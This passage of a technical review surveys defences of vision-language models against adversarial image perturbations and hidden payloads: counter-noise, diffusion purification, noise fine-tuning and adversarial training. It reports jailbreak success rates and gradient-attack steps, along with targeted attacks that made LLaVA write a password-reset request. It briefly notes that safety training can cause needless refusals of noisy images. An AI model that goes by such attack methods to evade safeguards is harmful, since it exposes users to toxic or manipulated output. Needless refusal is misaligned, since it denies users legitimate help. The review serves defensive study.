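The comparison has weaknesses. In earlier tests by Xing and colleagues, averaging over flips and crops alone raised CLIP's accuracy to 33.3%, and TTC does not use this averaging. In the AutoAttack results, another defence, Hedge Defense, has the same figures as undefended CLIP on every set of images, which suggests that the researchers did not apply it. Both methods are fast, taking 26 milliseconds per image for TTC and 44 for FPT-Noise. The experiments cover only CLIP, used as a classifier.

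### Counter-noise for models that write answers

F3, the method of Zhang, Xie and colleagues, works on complete VLMs. It uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each image vector contributes to the first word of the answer. Perturbations change these weights. F3 adds random noise to a copy of the image and records the attention A for both versions. It then computes how each pixel value affects the difference between them:

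g = gradient of ‖A(x) − A(x + noise)‖ with respect to x

Finally, it changes each pixel value by up to 32 levels in the direction that reduces the difference, with larger changes where the gradient is larger. The result looks noisier than the attacked image.

On 1,000 questions about photographs, an attack reduced InstructBLIP's score from 76.0 to 24.9, and F3 raised it to 54.7. On clean images, F3 lowered the score to 63.3, a serious drawback if attacks are rare. F3 also helped newer models. Under a different attack, it raised the score of a small Qwen2.5-VL from 22.7 to 47.6, compared with 80.5 on clean images.

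Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the effect to the noisy copy's attention approximating that of the unavailable clean image, but their own results cast doubt on this. Noise of up to 2 levels brought the copy's attention no closer to the clean pattern, yet F3 with this copy still reached 52.3. An earlier version of F3 scored about the same with a noisy copy (46.2) as a similar procedure did with the true clean image's attention (45.9). The gain may come mainly from changing the pixels that most affect the model's attention, which the attack probably also relies on. F3 would then work much like TTC, although its stated aim is to move towards a reference.

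F3's main advantage over DiffPure is speed. In a direct comparison, answering took 3.7 to 4.3 times as long with F3 as with no defence, and 48 to 58 times as long with DiffPure. DiffPure protected the model better, scoring 61.6 on attacked images against F3's 52.5. But F3 did better on questions about ImageNet pictures, scoring 65.1% on attacked images and 72.8% on clean ones, against 59.9% and 62.3% for DiffPure.

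The slowdown is fifty-fold partly because the task calls for short answers, which take so little time to generate that any fixed delay is large by comparison. Fu and colleagues measured a delay of 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure and 1.1 seconds for DiffCAP. Either may be a modest addition to the time taken to write a long description of a picture, but would be too long for live video.

Counter-noise also requires access to the model. TTC and FPT-Noise compute gradients through the vision encoder, and F3 computes them through the language model as well. Customers of a commercial service cannot do this, but they can purify an image before uploading it. DiffPure and DM-SUDS need only the image, and DiffCAP can use a separate CLIP encoder. Purifying the image first can also block the decoding route, as long as no program opens the original file.

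## Fine-tuning a model to tolerate noise

Noise strong enough to disrupt a perturbation can also make a VLM more likely to write harmful text. A developer can try to prevent this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, with noise added to the images. In the main study of this method, fine-tuning made three models safer, but most of the improvement also appeared on images without noise. The tuned models remained vulnerable to optimised perturbations unless a diffusion model purified the images first.

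### Noise as a safety hazard

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs an image together with each of 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic classifier rated the reply above 0.5 on any of several toxicity scales. The attack success rate (ASR) is well above zero even for an unmodified image, because the text alone often produces a toxic reply.

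Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 of the pixel range (about 26 levels) raised the ASR from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2-8B and from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4-13B. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the ASR rose only from 57.7% to 60.1%, a rise not much larger than the 1.6-point uncertainty that Wang and colleagues report for one of MiniGPT-4's results. The noise was slightly weaker than the noise that restored much of CLIP's accuracy in tests by Malik and colleagues. The safety tests appear to use a single benign picture, so the effect may differ for other pictures.

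The noise also lowered the models' scores on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, by 1.7 to 5.5 points. InternVL2's largest drop was in mathematics, where its score fell from 65.4 to 53.5.

Newer models showed the same weakness to different degrees. With noise of 70 levels, the ASR rose from 36.8% to 46.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.9% to 54.0% on InternVL2.5-8B, but only from 45.4% to 48.5% on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. With noise of 30 levels, it rose by 2.5 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL.

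*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that one group of harmful prompts succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B 54.7% of the time when paired with a noise image, 56.9% with a natural image and 48.3% with a blank one. Noise was no more dangerous than a natural image in this test, but the test did not include photographs with added noise.

Wang and colleagues suggest that noise moves an image into a region that the model's training covered poorly, where its safety training has less effect. This is plausible, but their formal argument implies that noise makes a harmful reply less likely. They define a loss that increases as the model's reply gets further from a harmful target, and then argue that noise is dangerous because it raises this loss.

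Experiments that use CLIP as a classifier, such as those of Tong and colleagues, cannot reveal this hazard, because CLIP does not write text.

### Training on noisy images

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on their own dataset, Robust-VLGuard. It contains 4,467 general instructions, which cover everyday questions, charts, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and long descriptions, and 2,000 safety instructions. Half of the safety instructions come from an earlier dataset, VLGuard, and concern the content of the image. The other half were originally text only. The researchers paired 500 of these with random photographs, to teach the models to stay safe when the picture is unrelated to the request, and left the other 500 without a picture.

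During training, each image had a 70% chance of receiving Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation was drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.15 of the pixel range, or about 3 to 38 levels on a 0-to-255 scale. Training took about three hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

To save computation, they used low-rank updates (LoRA), which leave each original weight matrix W in place and learn a small correction:

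W′ = W + (a/r) · B · A

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and a is a fixed scaling constant. With r = 16, the correction to a matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 weights needs 32,768 new numbers instead of about a million.

In LLaVA and InternVL2, the researchers applied these updates only to the vision encoder. In MiniGPT-4, they also trained the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. The language model stayed the same, so the encoder could make replies safer only by producing vectors that made it answer more cautiously. When a user sends text without an image, the tuned models behave exactly as before. The 500 safety instructions without an image could not have changed the encoder, unless the software supplied a blank image for them.

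A linear model shows what training on noise can achieve. Suppose the score w · x should equal a target y, and the training minimises the squared error. Averaged over noise n with standard deviation σ, this error is

average of ( w · (x + n) − y )² = ( w · x − y )² + σ²‖w‖₂²

The extra term favours small weights, which makes the score less sensitive to random noise. But a model trained to tolerate random noise may still be quite vulnerable to an optimised perturbation, which can move the score hundreds of times as far as random noise does.

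Wang and colleagues derive a more general version for small noise:

average loss ≈ loss on the clean image + (σ²/2) · T

where T is the sum of the loss's curvatures with respect to the individual pixel values. The training thus favours a loss that changes smoothly around each image. They also argue that noise leaves the average training gradient unchanged and so preserves performance on clean images. This contradicts their own formula, because the second term has a gradient too.

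### What the training changed

The table compares the original models with versions tuned on VLGuard without noise and versions tuned on Robust-VLGuard with noise. "Noisy" means noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model | ASR, clean / noisy | MM-Vet, clean / noisy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 59.9 / 54.4 |
| with VLGuard | 27.7% / 39.9% | 42.9 / 42.6 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% / 34.5% | 56.2 / 52.5 |
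| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% / 60.1% | 33.0 / 31.3 |
| with VLGuard | 50.3% / 52.3% | 28.8 / 29.8 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% / 42.3% | 30.3 / 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% / 44.1% | 26.7 / 24.0 |
| with VLGuard | 41.3% / 43.7% | 17.5 / 17.6 |
| with Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% / 16.5% | 26.9 / 27.3 |

Fine-tuning with Robust-VLGuard lowered the attack success rate against InternVL2 by 22.7 points on noisy images and 20.6 points on clean ones. Only the difference, about 2 points, reflects greater tolerance of noise. That difference was about 4 points for LLaVA and 9 for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA improved least overall and still gave toxic replies to more than four in ten prompts.

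After the training, only MiniGPT-4 was better at answering questions about noisy images. InternVL2's score on these questions fell by 1.9 points and LLaVA's by 1.5.

The results cannot show how much the noise contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not tune a model on the same data without noise. Comparing VLGuard with Robust-VLGuard does not isolate the effect of noise, because their instructions also differ. Wang and colleagues found that a higher proportion of safety data or longer training lowered the ASR. They chose both settings using InternVL2's results on the same two benchmarks, which may make its final scores slightly too favourable.

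Aggressive safety training can also lead a model to mistake harmless background noise for a sign of danger, according to *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which measures needless refusals. Robust-VLGuard should reduce this risk because its noise also appears on images paired with ordinary questions. A model trained on noisy images only alongside harmful requests could learn to refuse every noisy image.

### Purifying images for a noise-tolerant model

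As the linear model suggests, the tuned models remained vulnerable to optimised perturbations. With a budget of 32/255, the ASR was 62.5% on the tuned LLaVA and 53.7% on the tuned MiniGPT-4, only 3.5 and 5.7 points lower than on the originals. On the tuned InternVL2 it was 70.6%, up from 65.0% on the original.

Wang and colleagues therefore combined the tuned models with DiffPure and called the result DiffPure-VLM. It uses 50 to 150 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps, adding noise of about 22 to 66 pixel levels. They argue that at these settings DiffPure leaves some of a perturbation in place but makes it close to Gaussian noise, which the tuned model can tolerate.

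To test this, they subtracted the clean image from the purified one and examined the distribution of the remaining differences. One measure was kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur:

kurtosis = average of ( (v − m) / s )⁴

where v is a difference, m the mean and s the standard deviation. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Optimised perturbations have a lower value because the budget cuts off extreme changes. The figures below are averages over the three colour channels.

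| Budget | Before purification | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 32/255 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 64/255 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The second measure compares the sorted differences with those expected from a Gaussian distribution. At a budget of 32/255, the typical gap between the two fell from about 0.022 of the pixel range to 0.002 after 50 steps. Wang and colleagues call a result Gaussian-like if this gap is at most 0.01 and the kurtosis is between 3 and 6.

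A perturbation with a bell-shaped distribution can still be harmful, because the distribution does not depend on where in the image each value occurs. In the linear model, an attacker could draw the size of each change from a Gaussian distribution and choose its sign to match the corresponding weight. If half the weights were positive, the changes would look Gaussian but still move the score about 80% as far as a perturbation that changed every value by one standard deviation.

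The criterion also predicts the outcome poorly. For the 16/255 attack, 150 steps gave a kurtosis of 7.1, which is outside the Gaussian-like range, yet the tuned MiniGPT-4 had a lower ASR after 150 steps than after 50.

Results from the untuned MiniGPT-4 are better evidence. Attacks with budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 produced ASRs of 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. After 50 steps of purification, all three rates were between 44.5% and 45.5%, close to the 44.1% for a clean image with Gaussian noise of 30 levels. Purification made the stronger attacks about as successful as the weaker ones, but the model was still about as unsafe as it was with random noise.

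Even so, what remained after purification may have been more harmful than random noise of the same strength. For the 16/255 attack, the remaining differences had a standard deviation of about 7 levels. Random noise about twice as strong, at 15 levels, gave an ASR of 38.5%, compared with 45.0% for the purified image. Some of the perturbation's structure may have survived, or the cause may be that DiffPure shrinks the image to 256 × 256 pixels and enlarges it again. Purifying the clean image without added noise would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report this test.

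With the tuned models, purification brought the ASR close to the rate for clean images in most cases.

| Tuned model (ASR on clean images) | Budget | No purification | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (29.9%) | 16/255 | 72.5% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| | 32/255 | 70.6% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| | 64/255 | 57.3% | 40.9% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| LLaVA (43.6%) | 16/255 | 62.6% | 42.7% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
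| | 32/255 | 62.5% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 42.5% |
| | 64/255 | 57.5% | 42.1% | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (16.0%) | 16/255 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 15.8% | 9.8% |
| | 32/255 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| | 64/255 | 60.2% | 30.3% | 10.6% | 9.4% |

Fifty steps were too few for the strongest attack on InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4, and Wang and colleagues recommend 100 as a compromise. The attacks may not have been as strong as possible. A budget of 64/255 allows every change that 16/255 allows, so a thorough attack should do at least as well with the larger budget, but the attacks on InternVL2 and LLaVA did worse with it.

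How much the noise training adds to purification varies between models. The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* gives results for all versions at a budget of 32/255 and 50 steps. For InternVL2, the ASR was 53.1% for the original model, 35.7% with VLGuard and 33.4% with Robust-VLGuard, so safety training without noise did nearly as well as training with it. The corresponding rates were 58.5%, 51.1% and 43.9% for LLaVA, and 45.5%, 45.0% and 13.6% for MiniGPT-4. Most of the difference between the two fine-tuned versions of MiniGPT-4 was already present on clean images.

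Wang and colleagues also compared DiffPure with JailGuard, which runs the model on several altered copies of an input and checks whether the answers disagree. On the tuned LLaVA, JailGuard lowered the ASR from 62.5% to 48.9%, and DiffPure lowered it to 43.9%.

They did not report MM-Vet scores for purified images. This matters because a model that misunderstands a blurred picture may score low on toxicity by writing something harmless but useless. For MiniGPT-4, the ASR on purified attacks fell as low as 9.4%, well below the 16.0% for clean images, so purification did more than undo the attack. The combined defence may also make text in images as hard to read as DiffPure did in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

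### Payloads, other distortions and newer models

None of these experiments included a steganographic payload. An LSB payload changes pixel values by far less than the noise used in training, so it probably wouldn't affect a tuned encoder, but it probably doesn't affect the original encoder either. Fine-tuning cannot affect the decoding route, which bypasses the encoder. A model that learns to read through noise might also become better at reading an attacker's instruction written in faint text.

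Wang and colleagues also did not test an attacker who optimises the perturbation through the purification step. *PureProof* presents a VLM attack designed to withstand diffusion purification, so results against ordinary perturbations do not establish how safe the combined defence is.

Their noise was always Gaussian, and later work on other distortions has mostly measured accuracy, not safety. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the image vectors after the connector instead of to the pixels. During training, the method mixes Gaussian noise into about 10% of the vectors and replaces another 2% with a placeholder. The language model is trained to answer the question as usual, while a small additional network is trained to recover the clean image features from one of the language model's middle layers.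 The developer removes this network after training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

They tested the method on two versions of LLaVA and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions that were not used in training. Accuracy improved for every type of distortion. On ten benchmarks with percentage scores, Qwen2.5-VL gained an average of 2.9 points under severe noise, but it also gained 1.8 points on clean images, so only about one point of the gain reflects greater tolerance of noise. Text recognition remained fragile, with the OCRBench score falling from 84.2 on clean images to 33.7 under severe noise.

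In this training too, another component mattered more than noise. When Parikh and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with one component left out at a time, omitting the placeholders lowered the score more than omitting the noise on 11 of 14 benchmarks. Too much noise also reduced the benefit. The improvement on unseen distortions suggests that some tolerance carries over from one kind of random damage to another, but nobody had optimised those distortions to mislead the model.

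A developer can also reduce the effect of noise without further training. Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, group similar image vectors after the connector and keep one from each group. They then move each retained vector v towards the centre c of its group:

v′ = k · v + (1 − k) · c, with k = δ² / ( ‖v − c‖² + δ² )

where δ is the median distance from the centre. A vector far from the centre moves most, on the assumption that noise has displaced it. With only 16 of LLaVA's 576 vectors, the method scored 21.5% on MM-Vet after salt-and-pepper noise had replaced half the pixels, compared with 18.0% to 20.1% for three other ways of choosing vectors. With 144 vectors and the strongest Gaussian noise, it scored 15.5%, slightly below the best alternative at 15.8%. As with the fine-tuned models, much of its advantage was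 already present without noise: with 16 vectors, it scored 27.1% on clean images, against 21.1% to 23.9% for the others.

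## Adversarial training

Training on random noise leaves VLMs vulnerable to perturbations that an attacker computes. Adversarial training therefore computes such perturbations against the current model at every step and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. In the most detailed of the recent studies below, a LLaVA model trained this way kept almost half of its caption score under strong attacks with a budget of 8/255, while the ordinary model kept about 1%. The training lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images and much more on foggy or low-contrast ones.

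### Searching for the worst change

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss( F(x + δ), y ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters of the model F. The inner part looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage within the budget ε. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. The inner search usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD):

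1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. If a value is now further than ε from its original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically three to ten times in all.

The linear model from the previous section, in which the score w · x should equal y, shows how this differs from training on noise. The worst perturbation within the budget raises the squared error to

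( |w · x − y| + ε‖w‖₁ )²

If the model fits the clean image exactly, adversarial training still adds a penalty of ε²‖w‖₁², while random noise with a standard deviation of ε adds ε²‖w‖₂². For randomly chosen weights on a 224 × 224 image, the adversarial penalty is about 96,000 times as large, so it strongly discourages the many small, coordinated weights that an attacker exploits.

In a deep network, the inner search finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. Adversarial training therefore does not certify that the model is robust, and a model may resist the search it was trained against but fail under a more thorough one. A ten-step search also increases the computation for each update from one forward and backward pass through the model to about eleven.

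### What the training holds fixed

Many VLMs reuse an existing vision encoder, so most methods retrain only the encoder E and put it back into the VLM. The language model is still fitted to the old encoder's vectors, so the training needs a fixed reference that keeps the new vectors usable.

Two methods from before 2025 use different references. TeCoA keeps CLIP's text encoder T fixed and trains the vision encoder to match each attacked image x′ with the name of its class c:

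Loss = −log( e^cos(E(x′), T(c)) / Σₖ e^cos(E(x′), T(cₖ)) )

where the sum runs over all classes. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a copy of the original vision encoder, E₀, and trains the new one to give an attacked image the vector that the original gave the clean image:

Loss = ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

The choice of reference also determines which perturbations the model encounters in training. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. Perturbations computed with TeCoA's loss reduced CLIP's similarity between image and class name from 0.285 to 0.120, but reduced its similarity between image and detailed caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. An encoder trained on these perturbations learns to protect the class name more than the rest of the picture. After training on ImageNet, TeCoA was far more accurate than FARE on attacked ImageNet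 pictures (32.8% against 20.0%) but slightly less accurate on 16 other datasets (21.8% against 22.4%).

Waseda and colleagues therefore added captions to FARE's loss. A VLM described each training image in about 50 words, and the encoder learned to match the attacked image with its own caption t rather than with the others in the batch:

Loss = ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖² − λ · log( e^(cos(E(x′), T(t))/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(E(x′), T(tⱼ))/τ) )

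Here λ sets the weight of the captions and τ is a scaling constant. With a small version of CLIP and a budget of 4/255, this raised average accuracy under attack on the 16 collections to 25.8%. It also raised accuracy on clean images from FARE's 50.3% to 51.6%.

With the larger CLIP that LLaVA uses, the caption method scored 24.7% under attack, slightly below FARE's 25.5%. The gap comes from one two-class dataset of medical images. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which suggests that it gave every image the same answer. Without this dataset, the caption method scored 24.3% and FARE 23.5%.

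Longer descriptions may matter less than Waseda and colleagues suggest. They argue that adjectives and adverbs contribute to robustness because removing them lowered accuracy under attack from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions reduced to nouns alone scored 25.6%. All these tests used CLIP as a classifier.

### Preferences and dual supervision

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, trained the encoder on the text that a complete VLM writes. The model describes both the clean image and an attacked copy, and the training treats the description of the clean image as the preferred answer g and the other as the rejected answer b. Only the vision encoder changes. The loss is

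Loss = −log S( β · r(g, x) − β · r(b, x′) ) − λ · p · log π(g | x′)

where π(g | x′) is the probability that the model gives the preferred answer when it sees the attacked image, and r compares an answer's probability with its value before training, as log( π / π₀ ). S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term makes the good description more likely for the clean image and the bad one less likely for the attacked image. The second term makes the good description more likely for the attacked image too. Its weight p is the model's current confidence in each word, so words that the model already finds plausible count more.

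Running a large language model at every training step would take a lot of compute, so the vision encoder was trained with a language model of only 450 million parameters. The trained encoder was then moved into LLaVA-1.5, whose language model has about 7 billion.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, returned to captions. Their loss compares the attacked image's own caption t with the most similar wrong caption n in the batch:

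Loss = max( 0, cos(E(x′), T(n)) − cos(E(x′), T(t)) + a ) + γ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

The first term is zero once the correct caption leads by the margin a, which they set to 0.2. The second is FARE's loss, weighted by γ = 0.5. They describe the method as the first to use captions instead of class labels for adversarial training, but Waseda and colleagues had done so a year earlier.

Both studies put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked the model with a perturbation budget of 4/255. "Training budget" is the perturbation budget used in training.

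| Study | Encoder | Training budget | Captions, clean / attacked | General questions, clean / attacked | Questions about text, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdPO | original CLIP | – | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 |
| | FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 |
| | AdPO | 2/255 | 115.3 / 47.6 | 73.6 / 37.6 | 35.5 / 17.6 |
| Dual | original CLIP | – | 121.6 / 4.1 | 76.7 / 1.5 | 45.3 / 0.0 |
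| | FARE | 4/255 | 107.8 / 45.2 | 67.6 / 33.0 | 26.4 / 9.4 |
| | dual | 4/255 | 105.3 / 48.1 | 66.7 / 34.5 | 25.2 / 8.7 |

AdPO and dual fine-tuning reached similar caption scores under attack, but AdPO lost almost no performance on clean images. The comparison is rough because the studies used different training images and test samples.

Dual fine-tuning improves only slightly on FARE and gets most of its protection from FARE's term. At a budget of 2/255, the average caption score was 39.2 with that term alone, 30.1 with the caption term alone and 41.5 with both. However, robustness fell almost to zero when the researchers used the least similar wrong caption instead of the most similar one. This is hard to reconcile with the other scores, because FARE's term should have preserved most of the robustness. The researchers may have left that term out of this test.

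### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

FARE and its successors keep the new encoder close to the original CLIP so that an existing language model can use it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this closeness limits how robust the encoder can become. A plausible reason is that CLIP's vectors partly depend on fragile detail, so an encoder that must reproduce them cannot ignore that detail altogether.

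The researchers compared FARE and a similar method, Sim-CLIP, with encoders that were not constrained to match CLIP's image vectors. The most important of these are the AdvXL encoders, which were trained adversarially in earlier work, using web-scale collections of images and text. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G then received further adversarial training on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L did not. The researchers also tested a ViT-B/16 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. Because these encoders' vectors differ from CLIP's, LLaVA's connector and language model had to be trained to work with them.

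The table shows averages over two caption datasets and four question datasets, with 500 images from each. The single attack runs for 100 steps against one correct answer. The ensemble attack uses several correct answers and then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Both have a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | single | ensemble | Questions: clean | single | ensemble |
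|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
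| AdvXLCLIP-L, VLM also trained adversarially | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The ensemble attack removes two thirds of the caption score that FARE retains under the single attack, so testing with the single attack alone makes FARE look much safer than it is. Malik and colleagues report that AdPO improves on FARE, but its robustness to the ensemble attack is similarly limited.

FARE remained weak in a separate experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA's entire language model around each encoder. On one of the caption datasets, it scored only 18.0 under the ensemble attack, compared with 47.1 for AdvXL-G. FARE's weakness therefore does not come from a mismatch between its encoder and the language model.

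This does not prove that closeness to CLIP is the cause. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder, so size cannot explain its advantage over FARE, but its far larger amount of adversarial training data could. The ViT-B/16 was also trained without the constraint to stay close to CLIP, and it did worse than FARE, although it is also a smaller model. The AdvXL encoders are not independent of CLIP either, because their first stage of training matched images to vectors from CLIP's fixed text encoder. The results are good evidence for large-scale adversarial training on images with text. One could test the constraint itself by adding FARE's loss to AdvXL's training and changing nothing else.

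### Choosing an encoder before building the VLM

Training a VLM around every candidate encoder would be slow, so Malik and colleagues propose a cheaper test. They keep the robust encoder E fixed and train only a matrix W that translates its vectors into CLIP's, by minimising

Loss = 1 − cos( E₀(x), W · E(x) )

CLIP's text vectors can then classify the translated image vectors, and the researchers measure accuracy under a ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255. An encoder that stays accurate under this attack has kept both its robustness and the kind of meaning CLIP connects with words.

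AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G clearly outperformed four encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. The same difference appeared in LLaVA, but only three of the six robust encoders, two large and one small, went through both tests. These results are enough to show that the test can identify a poor encoder, but not that it can rank two good ones.

### Which parts of the VLM to train

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains the connector to translate image vectors for the language model, and the second trains the connector and the language model to follow instructions. Malik and colleagues added adversarial training in different places, using three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255.

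Adversarial training worked best in the second stage alone, with the vision encoder fixed. When training started from AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the ensemble-attack scores from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions. The caption gain is small for a test of 1,000 images, but accuracy rose on all four question datasets. Adding adversarial training to the first stage as well gave 42.0 for captions and 30.7% for questions, which hardly justifies the extra computation. Updating the vision encoder during the second stage reduced the caption score to about 35, presumably because instruction data is too limited to maintain what the encoder learned from web-scale training.

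With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same procedure lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.6% to 36.6%, while both scores under the ensemble attack stayed at or near zero. This is probably because the fixed encoder turned the attacked training images into misleading vectors. Training the language model to produce correct answers from such vectors teaches it to rely less on the image.

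### Other attacks and budgets

Robustness learned against one kind of perturbation carried over to several others. Malik and colleagues tested their final model with C&W, an older attack that optimises a different objective, and with sC&W, which produces smoother perturbations. The results were similar to those for the attacks in the table, but the comparison averages scores on clean and attacked images, which makes any differences between attacks look smaller.

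The protection also extended to perturbations larger than those used in training. On one caption dataset, adversarial training of the VLM added 3.9 points under the ensemble attack at 2/255, 4.0 at 4/255 and 3.1 at 8/255. On general questions, it added 2.6, 3.2 and 5.2 points at the same three sizes.

The researchers ran targeted attacks on 25 images, with 10,000 steps per image, to make LLaVA write one of three captions, such as a request to reset a password. The attacks almost always succeeded with CLIP. FARE resisted them at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while both versions with AdvXLCLIP-L largely suppressed them. At 4/255, the earlier AdPO study had found success rates of 100% for CLIP, 3% for FARE and 0% for AdPO, but 100 attempts per encoder were too few to distinguish FARE from AdPO.

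A robust encoder is harder to attack without access to it. Perturbations computed on CLIP with a budget of 8/255 lowered FARE's caption score only from 117.9 to 114.1. Perturbations computed on FARE lowered ordinary CLIP's score from 126.5 to 44.9, whereas those computed on AdvXL-H lowered it only to 111.8, so FARE evidently still shares many of CLIP's weaknesses.

Malik and colleagues also paired attacked images with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. At a budget of 16/255, LLaVA gave 573 toxic replies with CLIP, 274 with FARE, 217 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 196 after adversarial training of the VLM. At 128/255, FARE gave more toxic replies than CLIP (626 against 541), while the AdvXLCLIP-L versions gave 271 and 261. None of these models had been trained against such attacks. The results don't include a count for unmodified images, so it is unclear how many of the remaining toxic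 replies the perturbations caused.

### What the robustness costs

The most robust model in the table scored about five percentage points lower than CLIP on clean questions. Its loss on captions may be larger than reported. Malik and colleagues give an average of 92.1, but their scores for the two datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8. Accuracy on questions about text fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 36.3% after adversarial training of the VLM. Under the ensemble attack, the adversarially trained VLM answered only 18.4% of these questions correctly, so text remains a weak point even for a robust model.

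The models also became slightly worse at stating which objects are in a picture. On a test that combines missed and invented objects into one score, LLaVA reached 86.4 with CLIP, 84.8 with the most robust version and 77.1 with FARE.

The models' caption scores fell much more in bad viewing conditions. The table shows how much of its score each model lost between the mildest and most severe versions of a distortion.

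| Distortion | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

An encoder that has learned to ignore differences of a few levels probably also ignores them when they make up the visible content, as in a foggy street scene or a faded document. This could help against faint written instructions like those Zhu hid in photographs, but Malik and colleagues did not test such text.

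Using a robust encoder alongside CLIP does not avoid the trade-off, because the attacker only has to mislead the weaker encoder. With both AdvXL-G and CLIP, LLaVA scored 125.9 on clean captions and 10.9 under the single attack at 8/255. With AdvXL-G alone, it scored 110.4 and 75.6.

Adversarial training adds computation during development but does not slow the trained model for users. FARE, AdPO and dual fine-tuning need only a new encoder, and dual fine-tuning takes about 2% longer per training step than FARE. Most developers cannot carry out web-scale adversarial training, but the AdvXL encoders are publicly available. A developer who adopts one must still retrain the rest of the VLM. Three PGD steps were enough for adversarial training in the second stage. The caption score under the ensemble attack was 42.1 with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five.

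### Training on stego images

Pathade and others have proposed training VLMs on stego images so that the models learn to ignore hidden payloads. Pathade measured four defence layers, but this training was not among them. The four studies in this section used computed perturbations without payloads, so they do not measure how well training on stego images works either.

The effect of training on steganographic images would depend on how the developer chooses the payloads. A random LSB payload resembles noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels, so training on such images would be a very weak form of noise training. To benefit from adversarial training, the developer would have to search for the payload and placement that change the model's answer most. A pixel budget of 4/255 already includes every change that simple LSB embedding can make, but it may not include those made by unseen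 schemes.

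## How the defences compare, and how they fare when the attacker knows them

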